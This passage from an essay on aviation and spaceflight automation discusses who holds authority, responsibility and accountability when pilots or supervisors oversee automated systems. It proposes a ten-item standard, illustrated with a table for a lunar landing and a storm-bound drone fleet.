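Neogi and colleagues describe an *authority–responsibility mismatch*, in which one agent has the authority to act but another is responsible for the result. The responsible person then has to monitor the first agent, which adds to their work. Pritchett describes the legal form of this mismatch under US rules, which hold the pilot in command, even a remote one, responsible for the flight regardless of the automation. Pilots can hand authority to a computer and take it back, but they remain responsible throughout.

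ASTM distinguishes *authority*, the power to decide, from *responsibility*, the duty to complete a task, and *accountability*, the obligation to answer for what happened. What Pritchett calls responsibility is closer to ASTM's accountability. Blanks and colleagues think automation can have authority and responsibility, but that only a person or organisation can be accountable. They favour holding the company that operates the aircraft accountable, as it already is when it pays another firm to do its maintenance.

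The comparison with maintenance is imperfect because an airline can inspect a repair but may not be able to understand how a manufacturer's software makes decisions. Blanks and his co-authors therefore want manufacturers to define the software's limits and let operators configure it. They leave open how much responsibility the manufacturer should bear. The contributors include staff of Wing and Wisk, which have an interest in the outcome.

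Emergencies are harder still because, in the United States, only the pilot in command may break flight rules to deal with one. The operating company may not. If a drone loses its link and has no pilot in command, nobody has the authority to break a rule to avoid an accident. Blanks and colleagues suggest that regulators could approve certain emergency actions in advance, but this would not help in an unforeseen emergency.

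The same problem arises between vehicles. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) warns that automation will change who is accountable for keeping aircraft apart. The Überlingen collision had already shown the danger of leaving priorities unclear. JARUS leaves liability to national law, so its recommendations cannot settle who pays after an accident.

A standard could make each party responsible for what it can change. Supervisors would be responsible for problems they could see and correct in time, the manufacturer for the declared limits of its software, and the operating company for its staffing and the number of vehicles assigned to each person. Under such a standard, the MAX pilots would not be blamed for Boeing's assumptions about how they would react.

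The drawback is that several parties may blame each other, whereas a single pilot in command always has a clear duty to act. The person on watch can keep that duty even if others answer for failures that person could not prevent. In the United States, regulators would also have to change the rules, because an industry standard cannot override the pilot's legal responsibility.

### Ten items for each function

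Each approach contributes part of a workable standard, and the table combines these parts into ten proposed items. It fills them in, with illustrative figures, for a lunar crew choosing where to land and for a coordinator steering drones around a storm. "Open" means that NASA's manual-control clauses, or the FAA's fact sheet and published summaries of its draft drone rule, give no figure or specific requirement for that item.

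| Item | Lunar landing | Drone fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a safe site during the final approach | Redirect drones before a storm reaches them |
| Role holder | The commander, then a named second astronaut | The coordinator on duty, with a named replacement |
| Information | The target, slopes, boulders and remaining fuel | Drones affected, time left, batteries and landing sites |
| Time allowed | 20 seconds from the hazard appearing on the display (open) | Three minutes from the storm warning (open) |
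| Authority | The crew may change the site, fly by hand or abort | The coordinator may redirect or land any drone |
| Workload limit | No other task for the commander during the approach (open) | At most three drones needing individual commands at once (open) |
| If nobody responds | Land at the safest site found, or abort if none is safe | Each drone diverts to its own assigned site |
| Training | Simulated landings with failed sensors and false alarms | Storms and network failures affecting the whole fleet |
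| Evidence | Success rates of crews who do not know which fault is coming | Whole-fleet trials, then records of every intervention (open) |
| Responsibility | The commander for choices made in time, the manufacturer for the guidance (open) | The operating company, and the manufacturer for the ratio it declares |

The most important gap is the time allowed, because several other items depend on it. Without a stated time, nobody can judge whether the workload is acceptable or the training sufficient. Suppose the commander has 20 seconds and needs five to notice a boulder, six to compare sites and three to choose one. That takes 14 seconds, but if an alarm distracts the commander for ten more, the total rises to 24 and the landing has to rely on the response specified for when nobody acts.

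Not all ten items would need new rules. NASA already covers displays, aborts and handling, and the draft drone rule covers the company's responsibility and the supervision ratio. But a company that relies on a single command to move its whole fleet should also test that command with drones in different places and at different battery levels.

Kaliardos notes that when the FAA approves a crewed aircraft, it already examines potentially hundreds of functions and subfunctions, including the assumptions about the pilot behind each one. Manufacturers may still object that ten items for every function would mean too much paperwork. For a small drone flying over empty land, a regulator could accept a short entry for each item and concentrate on the functions that can hurt people.

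Fixed figures could also become outdated or suit one vehicle better than another. The European spacecraft standard avoids this by having each mission set its own reaction time. An aircraft standard could likewise let the manufacturer choose the time, then require tests showing that ordinary trained staff can meet it while doing the rest of their job.
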